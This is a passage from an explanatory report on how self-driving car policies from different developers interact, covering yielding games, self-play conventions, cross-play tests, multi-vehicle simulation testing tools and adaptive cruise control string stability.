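Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, analyze this effect for an automated car that plans around a human driver. In their model, the error from a constant bias in the predictions grows in proportion to l(l+1)/2 over l planning steps, while the error from random noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 10 steps, the error from bias is 55 times what it was after one step, and the error from noise is about 7 times. Mistaking a machine for a human would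 often produce a bias, since the prediction would be wrong in the same direction every time two particular fleets met. Wang and colleagues also find that looking further ahead improves a car's decisions only up to a point, after which the accumulated errors make them worse. Their result is an upper limit on the loss, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is on real streets.

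### A game on a narrow street

Suppose two cars reach opposite ends of a stretch that is wide enough for only one. Each chooses to go or to yield without knowing the other's choice. The costs here are illustrative:

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | Crash: 100 each | A pays 0, B pays 1 |
| **Car A yields** | A pays 1, B pays 0 | Stall: 3 each |

Game theorists usually call this type of game Leader. It differs from the better-known Chicken, in which a player who yields alone does worse than if both yield. Car A should yield if B goes, because 1 is better than 100, and go if B yields. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, each with one car going and the other yielding, but two identical cars have no way to choose between them.

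There is a third equilibrium, which treats both cars alike. Each goes with a probability p, set so that going and yielding cost the other car the same on average:

100p = 1p + 3(1 − p)

This gives p = 3/102 = 1/34. Both cars yield in (33/34)² of meetings, about 94%, and both go in (1/34)², about 0.09%. Only about 6% of meetings go smoothly. Each car loses 2.94 on average, hardly better than the 3 it would lose if both always yielded.

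Now suppose stalls become more expensive, perhaps because passengers complain or the city fines companies for blocked streets. With a stall cost of 10 instead of 3, the same calculation gives p = 10/109:

| Cost of a stall | Chance that a car goes | Meetings that stall | Meetings that crash | Average cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 94% | 0.09% | 2.94 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 82% | 0.84% | 9.17 |

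Stalls become somewhat less common, but crashes become nearly ten times as common. These percentages are not forecasts, because real cars can see each other start and brake in time. The direction of the change still matters, because pressure to avoid stalls makes cars take more chances when they have no way to decide who goes first.

Would more considerate cars do better? Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how much weight a person gives to other people's interests. In 2019, MIT News reported on a system by Schwarting and his team that estimates this quality in other drivers from how they drive. Including it made the system's predictions of their movements about 25% more accurate. Engineers can also build the same idea into a car's own goals. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses this formula for the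 reward:

R = cos φ · r_ego + sin φ · r_social

Here r_ego is the car's own reward, and r_social is the reward of the vehicles around it. An angle φ of 0° makes the car purely selfish, and 90° makes it purely altruistic. According to the paper, neither extreme is best for traffic as a whole.

Two careful cars can get stuck because each waits for the other to go first, as the narrow-street game shows. If each car counts only the other's costs, the balance becomes 100p + 1(1 − p) = 3(1 − p), so p, the chance that a car goes, falls to 1/51. Two perfectly altruistic cars then stall in 96% of meetings, slightly more often than two selfish ones.

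### Why a convention beats chance

Suppose instead that both cars follow the same convention, such as "the car going uphill goes first". They never stall or crash. The car that goes first gets a penalty of 0 and the car that yields gets 1, which is still less than the 2.94 it would get without the convention. If each car has priority half the time, the average penalty is 0.5. Neither car can gain by breaking the rule alone, because the yielding car would raise its penalty from 1 to 100. Raising the penalty for stalling doesn't make either car take more risks, since stalls no longer happen.

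Without a convention, cars can use chance to break the tie. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) considers four cars that arrive at the four arms of a junction with no clear order of priority. It cites a result from the theory of concurrent systems that deterministic choices alone cannot rule out a deadlock. In its simulations, the car with the highest priority sets off with probability 0.25 once it detects the deadlock, and so does any car that detected it a step earlier. If all four cars choose this way at once, exactly one sets off 42% of the time, none moves 32% of the time, and at least two start together 26% of the time.

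Random waiting times work better, because the cars can watch each other. Suppose two cars each wait a random time between 0 and 5 seconds, and each needs half a second to notice that the other has started. They start too close together 19% of the time. Extending the range to 10 seconds reduces this to about 10% but doubles the average time before the first car starts, from 1.7 to 3.3 seconds.

Random waiting also gives an advantage to cars with shorter waits. A car that waits between 0 and 2 seconds will start before one that waits between 0 and 5 seconds in 80% of meetings. If the other company then shortens its waits to match, the two cars will start too close together in time in 44% of meetings. Random waiting doesn't help once both cars are inside the narrow stretch, because one of them has to reverse. The Cybercab between two Waymos in Austin had no room to reverse.

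### Conventions that nobody chose

Policies trained by self-play often develop conventions of their own. A self-play test pairs a policy with copies of itself, while a cross-play test pairs it with policies from independent training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid each other if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so its robots never hit their own copies. In cross-play they crash half the time, a problem that testing with copies would never reveal.

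If three companies each picked a side this way, all three would have a one-in-four chance of agreeing. Otherwise, one company's cars would clash with the other two companies' cars.

Treutlein and colleagues also describe a game that suggests a solution. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Players trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so players from different training runs will usually fail to match. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. On the road, a slightly inefficient rule that every developer would independently think of may be better than a more efficient rule that is one of many. But Treutlein and colleagues show that an algorithm designed to find such options can end up with several equally good ones, in which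 case the players still need an arbitrary tie-breaker.

Sisask and colleagues saw something similar to the swerving robots' private convention when they tested their self-play driving policy. They set up 63 meetings between two copies, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed, but there were no collisions. Yet the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one case, so the copies' reliable way of settling who went first had almost nothing to do with the road markings.

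The same policy did worse among cars that ran a simulator's built-in software. It sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming toward it. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the situation. Sisask and colleagues say one of the policy's main failures was relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Their research models are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so the results are a poor guide to how often commercial systems would fail.

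One remedy is to give every policy the same reference point, and human driving is the obvious candidate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a model to imitate human drivers. They then trained a policy by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from that model:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π_θ)

Here L_RL is the ordinary training objective, τ is the imitation model and π_θ is the policy. D_KL measures how much the policy's choices differ from the imitation model's in the situations the policy encounters, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Among replayed recordings of human traffic, a policy trained by pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of runs. With only 30 minutes of human driving data, the rate fell to 0.7%.

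*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) directly tests cross-play for a similar method. It paired policies from five training runs in all 25 combinations, and they reached their goals about as often with policies from other runs as with copies of themselves. In one set of runs, both rates were 92.7%. Success fell when the other cars were replayed recordings, which could not make room in return.

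This is encouraging for companies that train on human driving, but the five runs differed only in their random seed. They used the same code, rewards and imitation model, while rival companies may share none of these. A human reference point will also help most where people have a clear convention, such as keeping to one side of the road. On a narrow street, drivers often settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights, which a recording of positions and speeds leaves out.

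### Does it pay to be assertive?

If car A can rely on car B to always yield, A's best choice on the narrow street is to go every time. A loses nothing, and B loses 1 at every meeting. Robotaxis are easy to exploit this way because many look distinctive, and what a rival's developers learn about one car applies to the whole fleet. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* cites an analysis in which Millard-Ball makes the same argument about people: if self-driving cars always yield, everyone else does best by taking the gap.

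The simulator study by Broaddus and colleagues offers some of the clearest evidence that assertiveness works. Adding up their trials gives these totals:

| Automated car | Went before the human driver | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 185 of 195 trials | 95% |
| Trained on human drivers | 84 of 200 trials | 42% |
| Always yields | 48 of 199 trials | 24% |

The car that never yielded went first in 70 of 74 trials even when the human had the right of way. But these trials took place in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody and aggressive driving draws no attention from police or journalists.

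Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* found that human drivers cut in a median of 7.58 meters ahead of Waymo's cars, against 9.57 meters ahead of human-driven ones. The difference remained when the cars they cut in front of were traveling at similar speeds. The paper suggests that drivers may be exploiting a car that won't respond aggressively, may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably, or both. But drivers who cut in on a Waymo were also going faster relative to it, so the gap was usually widening, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Gaps under 5 meters, the most aggressive kind, were less common ahead of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%). Some of the difference may therefore not come from drivers taking advantage of Waymo.

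*Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) presents a system that estimates each nearby driver's style and adjusts the car's own driving to prevent "road bullying" cut-ins. In simulations, it protected the car's right of way and in most cases also reduced risk. If rival companies adopted such systems, each company's cars could mistake the others' normal driving for bullying and respond to it.

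Commercial pressure could push in the same direction. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people compete in a simplified technology race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A robotaxi company losing customers because its rides are slow would face a similar temptation, although the experiment did not involve cars and a company has lawyers and engineers to restrain it.

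However, the argument that companies will drift toward assertiveness has a gap. Against a car that always goes, yielding is the best response, because it means a loss of 1 instead of 100. A company whose cars always yield therefore gains nothing by making them more assertive unless its rival notices and backs down. The danger is that each company counts on the other to back down. If each car went in 10% of contested meetings, independently of the other, both would go in 1% of them.

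This would also harm careful cars. In the training runs of Sisask and colleagues, about half of all collisions involved a car whose weight for avoiding collisions was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such cars would appear in about a fifth of random pairs. The other car's weight made little difference, so a company can't fully protect its passengers from a rival's reckless cars by making its own more cautious.

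For now, other robotaxis probably have little influence on how assertive companies make their cars, because those cars meet human drivers far more often. Waymo said it made its cars more assertive because of city traffic in general. Clashes between fleets are more likely to be a side effect of tuning for human drivers than the result of a contest between companies.

### What keeps assertiveness in check

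Companies' cars meet repeatedly, so they could reward cooperation and punish pushing in. Suppose two fleets take turns on the narrow street, at an average cost of 0.5 per meeting. One day, a car from fleet A goes when it should have yielded, and the car from fleet B brakes in time, so fleet A saves 1. If fleet B responds by ignoring the convention at the next meeting, both cars are back to an average cost of 2.94. That is 2.44 more than if the convention had held, so fleet A loses more than it saved by pushing in.

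*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested retaliation against people in an online experiment with a simplified driving task. Some participants took the right of way from a self-driving car, and they did so again significantly less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. Retaliation would be harder between companies. Fleet B would have to distinguish a deliberate push from a perception error, and carrying out the punishment would put its own cars at a disadvantage. The company might also be reluctant to defend deliberately uncooperative driving in court.

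*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five strategies for giving way and found that courteous cars could benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, selfish cars kept traffic moving better than altruistic ones but were less safe.

Regulators and public opinion also restrain companies. NHTSA, for example, asked Tesla about its Mad Max profile. But they respond mainly to crashes, official complaints and viral videos. A company doesn't have to file a federal report when its car takes a contested space without touching anything, so it could make its cars slightly more assertive every month without attracting attention.

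Not all of that would be bad, because excess caution also does harm. MIT News noted that hesitant self-driving cars cause bottlenecks at four-way stops, and suggested that their hesitation may also lead impatient drivers to rear-end them. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, studied camera recordings of left turns at four junctions in Washington, DC. The automated cars generally kept a longer time to collision with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers did. But the vehicles directly behind them smoothed out changes in speed slightly less well than vehicles behind human drivers, possibly because the automated cars' hesitation was hard to anticipate. Pedestrians also hesitated in front of automated cars in 9 of the 23 cases that Elayan and Kontar identified, although the recordings contained only 28 automated cars. In some of these cases, the car kept a smooth,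 steady speed, which may have given the pedestrian no sign that it would yield.

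## What happens when several self-driving systems share a simulated road?

Simulation lets developers stage an encounter thousands of times without risk. Usually only one car runs the software being tested. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular simulators such as CARLA move the other cars by simple rules or replay the recorded paths of real ones. These methods are good enough to check whether a car stops at a red light, but they can miss failures that arise when two cars react to each other.

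Suppose car A is in the left lane of a three-lane highway, car B is in the right lane, and both need to move into the middle lane. In one test, A runs the real software and B follows a script that moves it to the middle after 4 seconds. A detects this and stays in its lane. In another test the roles are reversed, and B stays in its lane. The software passes both tests. If both cars run it, they may start to move over at the same moment, and each may keep going because it predicts that the other will turn back. The scripted tests can't show this because a scripted car never responds to what the tested car does.

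In simulations reported in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), an automated car avoided a scripted car in two tests, but two automated cars collided when they drove between the same starting points and destinations. Scripted traffic can also make software look worse than it is. For example, the policies in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* did worse among replayed cars that could not make room for them.

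Putting real software in every car creates a different problem, which is that there are too many possible tests to run them all. If each of six cars can start in any of 20 places, there are 20⁶ = 64 million combinations, even without varying the speeds. At 30 seconds of computing per test, running them all would take about 60 years. Researchers therefore use programs that search for the combinations most likely to cause trouble.

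### Searching for collisions

Cavaleri and colleagues built a search program called EVITA. It starts with 10 random scenarios, each of which lists several cars with their starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of any traffic lights. EVITA runs the scenarios, ranks them and creates new ones from the best. It might move a car by up to 50 meters, add or remove a car, or combine the cars from two scenarios. The ranking comes from NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm that can pursue several goals at once. EVITA has three:

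- as many interactions between cars as possible
- interactions that differ from those in earlier scenarios
- as few cars as possible, so that engineers can understand what went wrong

An interaction occurs when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car, is a likely reason. One of the two systems in the tests, FrenetiX, makes a new plan at every step, even when nothing has changed. For this system, EVITA adds up the distances between where the old plan and the new plan would put the car at each future moment:

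D = Σ ‖p_old(t) − p_new(t)‖

If the new plan shifts each of 10 future positions by half a meter, D is 5 meters. EVITA counts an interaction only if D exceeds a threshold.

None of the three goals involves collisions directly. The idea is that scenarios in which cars keep changing their plans in new ways will also produce new kinds of crashes. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also runs real software in several cars, searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. Cavaleri and colleagues argue that this makes it find the same problems repeatedly.

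Cavaleri and colleagues compared the tools on FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, and on Baidu Apollo, a full driving system. The FrenetiX tests used two to eight cars on five maps of suburban roads and highways. The Apollo tests used two to five cars on a block in Sunnyvale, California, which has one junction with traffic lights and one with stop signs. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions and DoppelTest found 30. Sorted by the part of the car that was hit, the relative speed and the angle, EVITA's collisions fell into 14 distinct types and DoppelTest's into 4. With FrenetiX, EVITA found more distinct types on every map. Most impacts had a relative speed of around 10 or 20 km/h, and many came from failed attempts to overtake.

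The results only partly support the idea behind EVITA. With Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but fewer types of collision, so variety alone can't explain how many types a tool finds. Both tools search for dangerous situations, so the total of 53 collisions doesn't show how often Apollo cars would crash in normal traffic. Both also run real driving software in every car, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 53 a scripted test would have missed.

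Cavaleri and colleagues used the same software for all the cars on a road in their experiments, but they describe the work as a step toward testing cars from different manufacturers.

### Searching for deadlocks

Cheng and colleagues built a similar tool, STCLocker, to find deadlocks using wait-for graphs inferred from the cars' movements. A car counts as stopped once its speed has stayed below a threshold, such as 0.01 meters per second, for 5 seconds.

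The search favors scenarios in which the cars' paths cross and the cars arrive slowly and at about the same time. For two cars that reach a shared spot at times t_A and t_B with speeds v_A and v_B, the timing score is

φ = |t_A − t_B| + v_A + v_B

and lower is better. Suppose car A arrives after 8 seconds at 3 meters per second, and car B after 12 seconds at 4 meters per second. The score is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. STCLocker can then delay A's start by 2 seconds and bring B's forward by 2 seconds, so that both arrive after 10 seconds. If their speeds stay the same, the score falls to 7. Adding seconds to meters per second makes no physical sense, but the score only has to rank scenarios.

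Cheng and colleagues tested two systems at a four-way junction, a T-junction, a roundabout and a highway merge. Roach is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, while OpenCDA follows rules and lets its cars exchange messages. Each search ran for two hours. The researchers also watched recordings of the deadlocks that the detector had flagged, to see which were real. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with all four locations added together:

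| Search method | Roach: flagged | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: flagged | OpenCDA: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker flagged 188.2 deadlock scenarios across both systems, of which 94.6 were confirmed. DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives, flagged 58.8, of which 34.2 were confirmed. About half of STCLocker's alarms were false, but it still found almost three times as many real deadlocks. When a simple timer flagged any car standing still for too long, only 46% of its alarms with Roach and 20% with OpenCDA were real. Data on stopped cars may therefore be an unreliable way to count standoffs on real streets.

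Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA because STCLocker flagged about half as many deadlocks with Roach. This argument is weak because the confirmed counts are nearly equal. The random scenarios are better evidence, since OpenCDA had four times as many confirmed deadlocks as Roach in them. OpenCDA's cars deadlocked even though they exchanged messages. In one highway merge, a car slowed down to join a line of cars behind another, while the leading car slowed down to avoid it, and both stopped.

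Every automated car in a scenario ran the same software, as in the EVITA tests, so these failures, like the standoffs between Waymos, did not come from differences between driving policies.

### A safety layer in each car

A company could try to prevent these failures by adding a safety layer, a separate monitor that overrides the driving policy when it predicts danger. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on InterDrive, a set of 46 routes in the CARLA simulator. Each route has two to eight automated cars whose paths overlap, along with background traffic, pedestrians and cyclists. Eighteen routes go through junctions, 20 involve merging and 8 involve changing lanes.

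ARGUS is a safety layer that protects one car at a time, taking over when it predicts a hazard and returning control afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested it with three research systems, TCP, UniAD and VAD, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into a planned path. They fitted ARGUS to every automated car, and again all the automated cars on a route ran the same system.

| System | Collisions without ARGUS | Collisions with ARGUS | Deadlocks without ARGUS | Deadlocks with ARGUS |
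|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 9 | 18 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 1 | 16 |

Collisions fell sharply with all three systems, by 235 in total, but deadlocks rose by 26. Wang and colleagues explain that each car gives way without knowing that the other is giving way too, as on the narrow street. Some of the new deadlocks may also be encounters that would otherwise have been crashes. The overall result is a net gain for safety, but it suggests that companies could each make their own cars safer and still end up with more blocked streets.

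### A safety layer for the whole junction

Wang and colleagues' own system, CoSafe, moves the safety layer out of the cars and into a roadside unit, a computer with sensors and a radio that covers one stretch of road. It works as follows:

1. Each car sends the unit its position, speed, planned path and a processed view of its surroundings.
2. The unit combines this with data from its own sensors and predicts where everything on the road will be over the next 3 seconds.
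3. It looks for four hazards: a collision, a car about to run a red light or stop sign, a deadlock, and a car standing still for no good reason.
4. For each car in danger, it generates several possible paths, one of which is simply to brake. It then picks one path per car so that none of them conflict.
5. Those cars follow the new paths, and all the others keep to their own plans.

When two paths cross, the car that would reach the shared space first has priority. The unit stores this decision so that priority doesn't switch between the cars a moment later. CoSafe needs no changes to the driving software, but every participating company has to let an outside computer steer its cars.

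The researchers tested CoSafe with seven systems: TCP, UniAD, VAD, Autoware, LMDrive (which uses a language model), CoDriving (whose cars share what they detect) and CoLMDriver (whose cars negotiate through a language model). With CoSafe, total collisions across the seven sets of tests fell from 371 to 30, deadlocks from 56 to 18, stalls from 53 to 12, and failures to obey stop signals from 12 to zero. CoLMDriver, which already coordinated its cars, improved the least, but its collisions still fell from 18 to 6.

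When CoSafe was used with VAD, deadlocks rose from 1 to 5. Many of the deadlocks under CoSafe occurred when cars were already too close for any forward path to work, so it made them all stop. It can't tell a car to reverse, which is often the only way out of a standoff on a narrow street. About one in six of its interventions was also unnecessary, by the researchers' measure.

The most informative experiment changed how the roadside unit chose the new paths for TCP cars:

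| Method | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 21 | 4 |
| Best path for each car separately | 82 | 1 |
| Random pauses for cars in conflict | 26 | 8 |
| Priority in order of arrival | 18 | 2 |
| Joint choice for all cars in danger | 2 | 1 |

Choosing a path separately for each car almost quadrupled the number of collisions compared with choosing the paths jointly, even though the unit had every car's position and planned route in both versions. Better sensors or shared data would not have fixed this, because the separate method never checked the new paths against each other, and two paths that each look safe can still cross.

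The random pauses also did worse than no safety layer. Each car in conflict had a 50% chance of braking, for at most eight time steps, or about 2 seconds. That may have been too short to separate the cars. Giving cars priority by order of arrival worked better, but there were still 18 collisions.

Checking for deadlocks was also necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed the checks for deadlocks and stalls, collisions stayed at 2 but deadlocks rose to 9, more than TCP had without any safety layer.

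### Late and lost messages

A roadside unit can help only if its instructions arrive in time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 meters in 250 milliseconds and 7 meters in 500. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of delaying or dropping messages from the unit to TCP cars. The driving score in the table ranges from 0 to 100 and is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. The last column is the total number of collisions, deadlocks, stalls and missed stop signals.

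| Condition | Driving score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 71.4 | 34 |
| CoSafe, messages on time | 92.4 | 3 |
| CoSafe, 250 ms delay | 90.0 | 8 |
| CoSafe, 30% of messages lost | 90.3 | 8 |
| CoSafe, 500 ms delay | 83.1 | 12 |

CoSafe still helped in every case. Losing a message does limited harm because the car falls back on its own plan and another instruction soon follows. A late message can do more harm because the car follows an instruction based on positions from half a second earlier.

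These tests were fairly gentle. They affected only messages from the unit to the cars, and delays in the other direction would also have made the unit's information about the road out of date. The researchers also didn't test what happens when one company's cars take part and another's refuse, which may be the more likely problem in a city with several robotaxi companies. CoSafe would have to treat the cars that refused as obstacles it can't control.

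### Does mixing itself do harm?

The closest these studies come to testing a mixed fleet is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues put different systems on the same road. They assigned TCP, LMDrive and UniAD to the cars on each route in rotation, so 31.3% of the cars ran TCP and 34.4% ran each of the others. With at most eight cars on a route, at least three-quarters of the possible pairs of cars ran different systems.

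The researchers wanted to know whether CoSafe would still work, and it did. But their numbers also allow a rough check of whether mixing does harm. If it made no difference, the mixed run should resemble the average of the three systems' separate runs, weighted by their share of the cars. For collisions without a safety layer, the calculation is

0.313 × 21 + 0.344 × 15 + 0.344 × 142 ≈ 61

where the three counts belong to TCP, LMDrive and UniAD. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

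| | Mixed run, no safety layer | Weighted average, no safety layer | Mixed run, CoSafe | Weighted average, CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 55.2 | 56.6 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| Collisions | 51 | 61 | 9 | 6 |
| Deadlocks | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Stalls | 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Without a safety layer, the mixed run had fewer collisions than the average and about the same driving score. The small difference in score isn't evidence of harm, because InterDrive multiplies the penalty factors of all the automated cars on a route. Suppose a good car has a penalty factor of 0.9 and a bad one 0.3, whichever car they drive with. A route with two good cars gets 0.81 and a route with two bad ones gets 0.09, for an average of 0.45. A route with one of each gets 0.27. So a mixed run would tend to score below the average even if mixing had no effect on how any car drove.

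The only sign of trouble is the number of stalls, which was 18 in the mixed run against an average of about 12. Cautious cars may stop more often when the cars around them behave in unfamiliar ways. LMDrive could plausibly account for the increase, since it had 24 stalls when it drove only with copies of itself, but the published totals don't show which system's cars stalled. With CoSafe, the mixed run did slightly worse than the average on most measures, although the counts are too small to mean much.

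UniAD accounts for 49 of the 61 expected collisions, so the comparison mainly shows that a system that drives badly may crash less often among better drivers than among its own copies. TCP had 21 collisions when it was the only system on the routes, while the mixed run had 51 on the same routes. A company with careful cars could therefore be worse off in a mixed fleet, even if the average number of collisions stays the same.

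The training data of Sisask and colleagues show a similar pattern. Here, a car is reckless if its weight for avoiding collisions was below 0.1, and careful otherwise. Pairs of reckless cars made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions, which is 8 times the average rate. Mixed pairs had about 2.3 times the average rate, and pairs of careful cars about 0.6 times. The rate for mixed pairs is well below 4.3, the midpoint of the other two rates. But meeting a reckless car was still almost four times as risky for a careful car as meeting another careful one. All of these cars ran the same network and had trained together, so differences in recklessness are enough to produce this pattern without any clash of conventions.

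These results are not a forecast for real robotaxis. UniAD had 142 collisions on 46 routes, and no company could run a service with that record. CoLMDriver took an average of 4.8 seconds to compute each step, which is far too long for a real street. Commercial systems probably differ in smaller and subtler ways, and the harm from mixing them could be too rare to show up in 46 routes.

### Pairing policies that never trained together

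Cross-play tests, which pair policies from independent training runs, are a more direct way to check for clashing conventions. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) ran an early one for driving in the paper that introduced Nocturne, a simple simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars. They took five training runs of the same method and tested every combination on the same 100 scenes, with half the cars in each scene using the policy from one run and half using the policy from another. The cars did about as well with cars from a different run as with cars from their own.

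That may only mean that the cars weren't good enough to have learned conventions. About 20% of them collided and 72% reached their goals. They did worst in scenes where their path crossed another car's. Vinitsky and colleagues warned that clashes could still emerge as policies improved and learned arbitrary ways of deciding who goes first.

The policies in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* drove much better, and they too succeeded about as often with other policies as with copies of themselves. For policies moved from Boston to Singapore, the two average success rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at all 19 training stages compared. Tests with Boston and Pittsburgh as the new cities gave similar results, so the 2022 warning has not come true for this method.

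The researchers credit the human driving data that all five runs started from. This is plausible, but the cross-play test covered only policies that started from that data. A version trained without human data reached its goals 99% of the time with copies of itself, and pairing policies from its different training runs with each other would have shown whether the human data made the difference. The scenes also lasted only 9 seconds. STCLocker identifies a deadlock only after 5 seconds of standstill, so a test this short could easily miss one, although a deadlocked car would still fail to reach its goal.

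The five runs also shared their code, a limitation that *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), a paper on coordination between AI agents in general, partly addresses. Researchers usually measure compatibility as the gap between two averages:

gap = (mean score with copies) − (mean score with policies from other runs)

With five runs, the first average covers 5 pairings and the second covers 20. If all five runs use one implementation, a small gap between the averages may reflect shared coding choices. The paper proposes pairing policies from different implementations of the same algorithm, after removing policies that do badly even with their own copies. Rival robotaxi companies differ more than that, since they needn't use the same algorithm.

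Varying driving styles in training doesn't solve the problem either. *TerraTransfer* (2026) varies the score weights from car to car, as Gigaflow does, so a policy encounters both cautious and assertive drivers. But all of these drivers are copies of the same network, learning at the same time, so the policy may still never encounter a car that settles priority in a different way.

A better test would put several companies' systems on the same simulated road, but even open research systems are hard to combine. FrenetiX and Apollo each depend on their own simulator, so Cavaleri and colleagues had to test them separately. Testing five companies' systems would also involve 10 pairs, and four of those pairs would need retesting whenever one company updated its software. No published study appears to have tested commercial systems together in this way.

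## What does mixed-brand cruise control show?

Researchers have tested different manufacturers' adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems together on test tracks and public roads. ACC holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car when it gets too close to the one ahead. It assists the driver rather than fully automating the car. But every manufacturer writes its own control policy and keeps it secret, and cars running these different policies follow one another on real roads every day.

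Most ACC systems aim for a constant time gap to the car ahead, so the distance grows with speed. Drivers can usually choose from a few gap settings, from short to long. The tests show how cars further back respond when the first car in a line briefly slows down.

### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose a car slows by 1 m/s and then recovers, and the car behind it slows by 1.1 m/s. The second car has a gain of 1.1, which is its speed change divided by that of the car ahead. Gain depends on frequency, meaning how quickly the car ahead slows and speeds up again. A car may smooth out a brief tap of the brakes but amplify a change in speed that takes half a minute. A line of cars is string stable if every car's gain is 1 or less at every frequency, so that no car amplifies a disturbance. A car that fails this test can still be harmless much of the time. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in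 *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that the ACC of a 2015 electric car was string unstable but still damped some disturbances.

Gains multiply along the line. Here are three lines of ten followers, with made-up gains at a single frequency:

| Gains | Combined gain | A 1 m/s dip after ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 for every car | 1.21 per pair | 2.6 m/s |
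| 1.2 and 0.85, alternating | 1.02 per pair | 1.1 m/s |
| 1.2 and 0.8, alternating | 0.96 per pair | 0.8 m/s |

Both alternating lines include the same car with a gain of 1.2, but the dip grows in one line and shrinks in the other, so the outcome depends on the mix as well as on each car. The order also affects how much individual cars slow. If the five cars with a gain of 1.2 come first, followed by the five with 0.8, the last car still slows by only 0.8 m/s, but the fifth slows by 2.5 m/s.

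Two policies that are each unstable on their own can be stable when mixed. Suppose brand A has a gain of 1.1 for slow swings and 0.8 for quick ones, while brand B has a gain of 0.8 for slow swings and 1.1 for quick ones. A line of either brand alone amplifies one kind of swing, but in an alternating line each pair of cars has a gain of 0.88 for both kinds. If every car's gain is at or below 1 at every frequency, so is the gain of any line of these cars, whatever the brands and their order. This assumes that each car reacts only to the one ahead, and in proportion to what that car does.

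### Seven models, all unstable

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car changed speed in a set pattern and the test car followed with its ACC on. The researchers then fitted a formula to each car's behavior, which without its delay term is:

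acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(v_lead − v)

Here s is the distance to the car ahead, η the distance at a standstill, T the time gap and v the car's own speed. The weight k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong distance, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review of the field, give a general condition for string stability. For this formula it becomes:

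k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

Longer gaps and stronger responses both improve string stability. For one of the seven cars, a full-size sedan, the left side was only 0.59 on the shortest setting, where T was 0.82 seconds. The longest setting raised T to 2.05 seconds but the left side only to 0.74, because the car also responded half as strongly to differences in speed. All seven models were string unstable on both settings.

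Delay makes each car amplify disturbances more. The fitted delay for the sedan on its shortest setting was 0.95 seconds. With that delay, the formula gives a gain of up to 1.28, for swings that take about 35 seconds. Without it, the highest gain would be 1.13. Over seven cars, a disturbance would grow to 5.6 times its original size with the delay, compared with 2.4 times without it.

Gunter and colleagues also put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, all on the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 mph to 44. Each follower braked harder than the one before it, and the last dropped to 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25, by an average factor of 1.23 per car. The test clearly demonstrates string instability, but it can't show the effect of mixing brands because all seven followers were the same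 model.

### Different brands in one line

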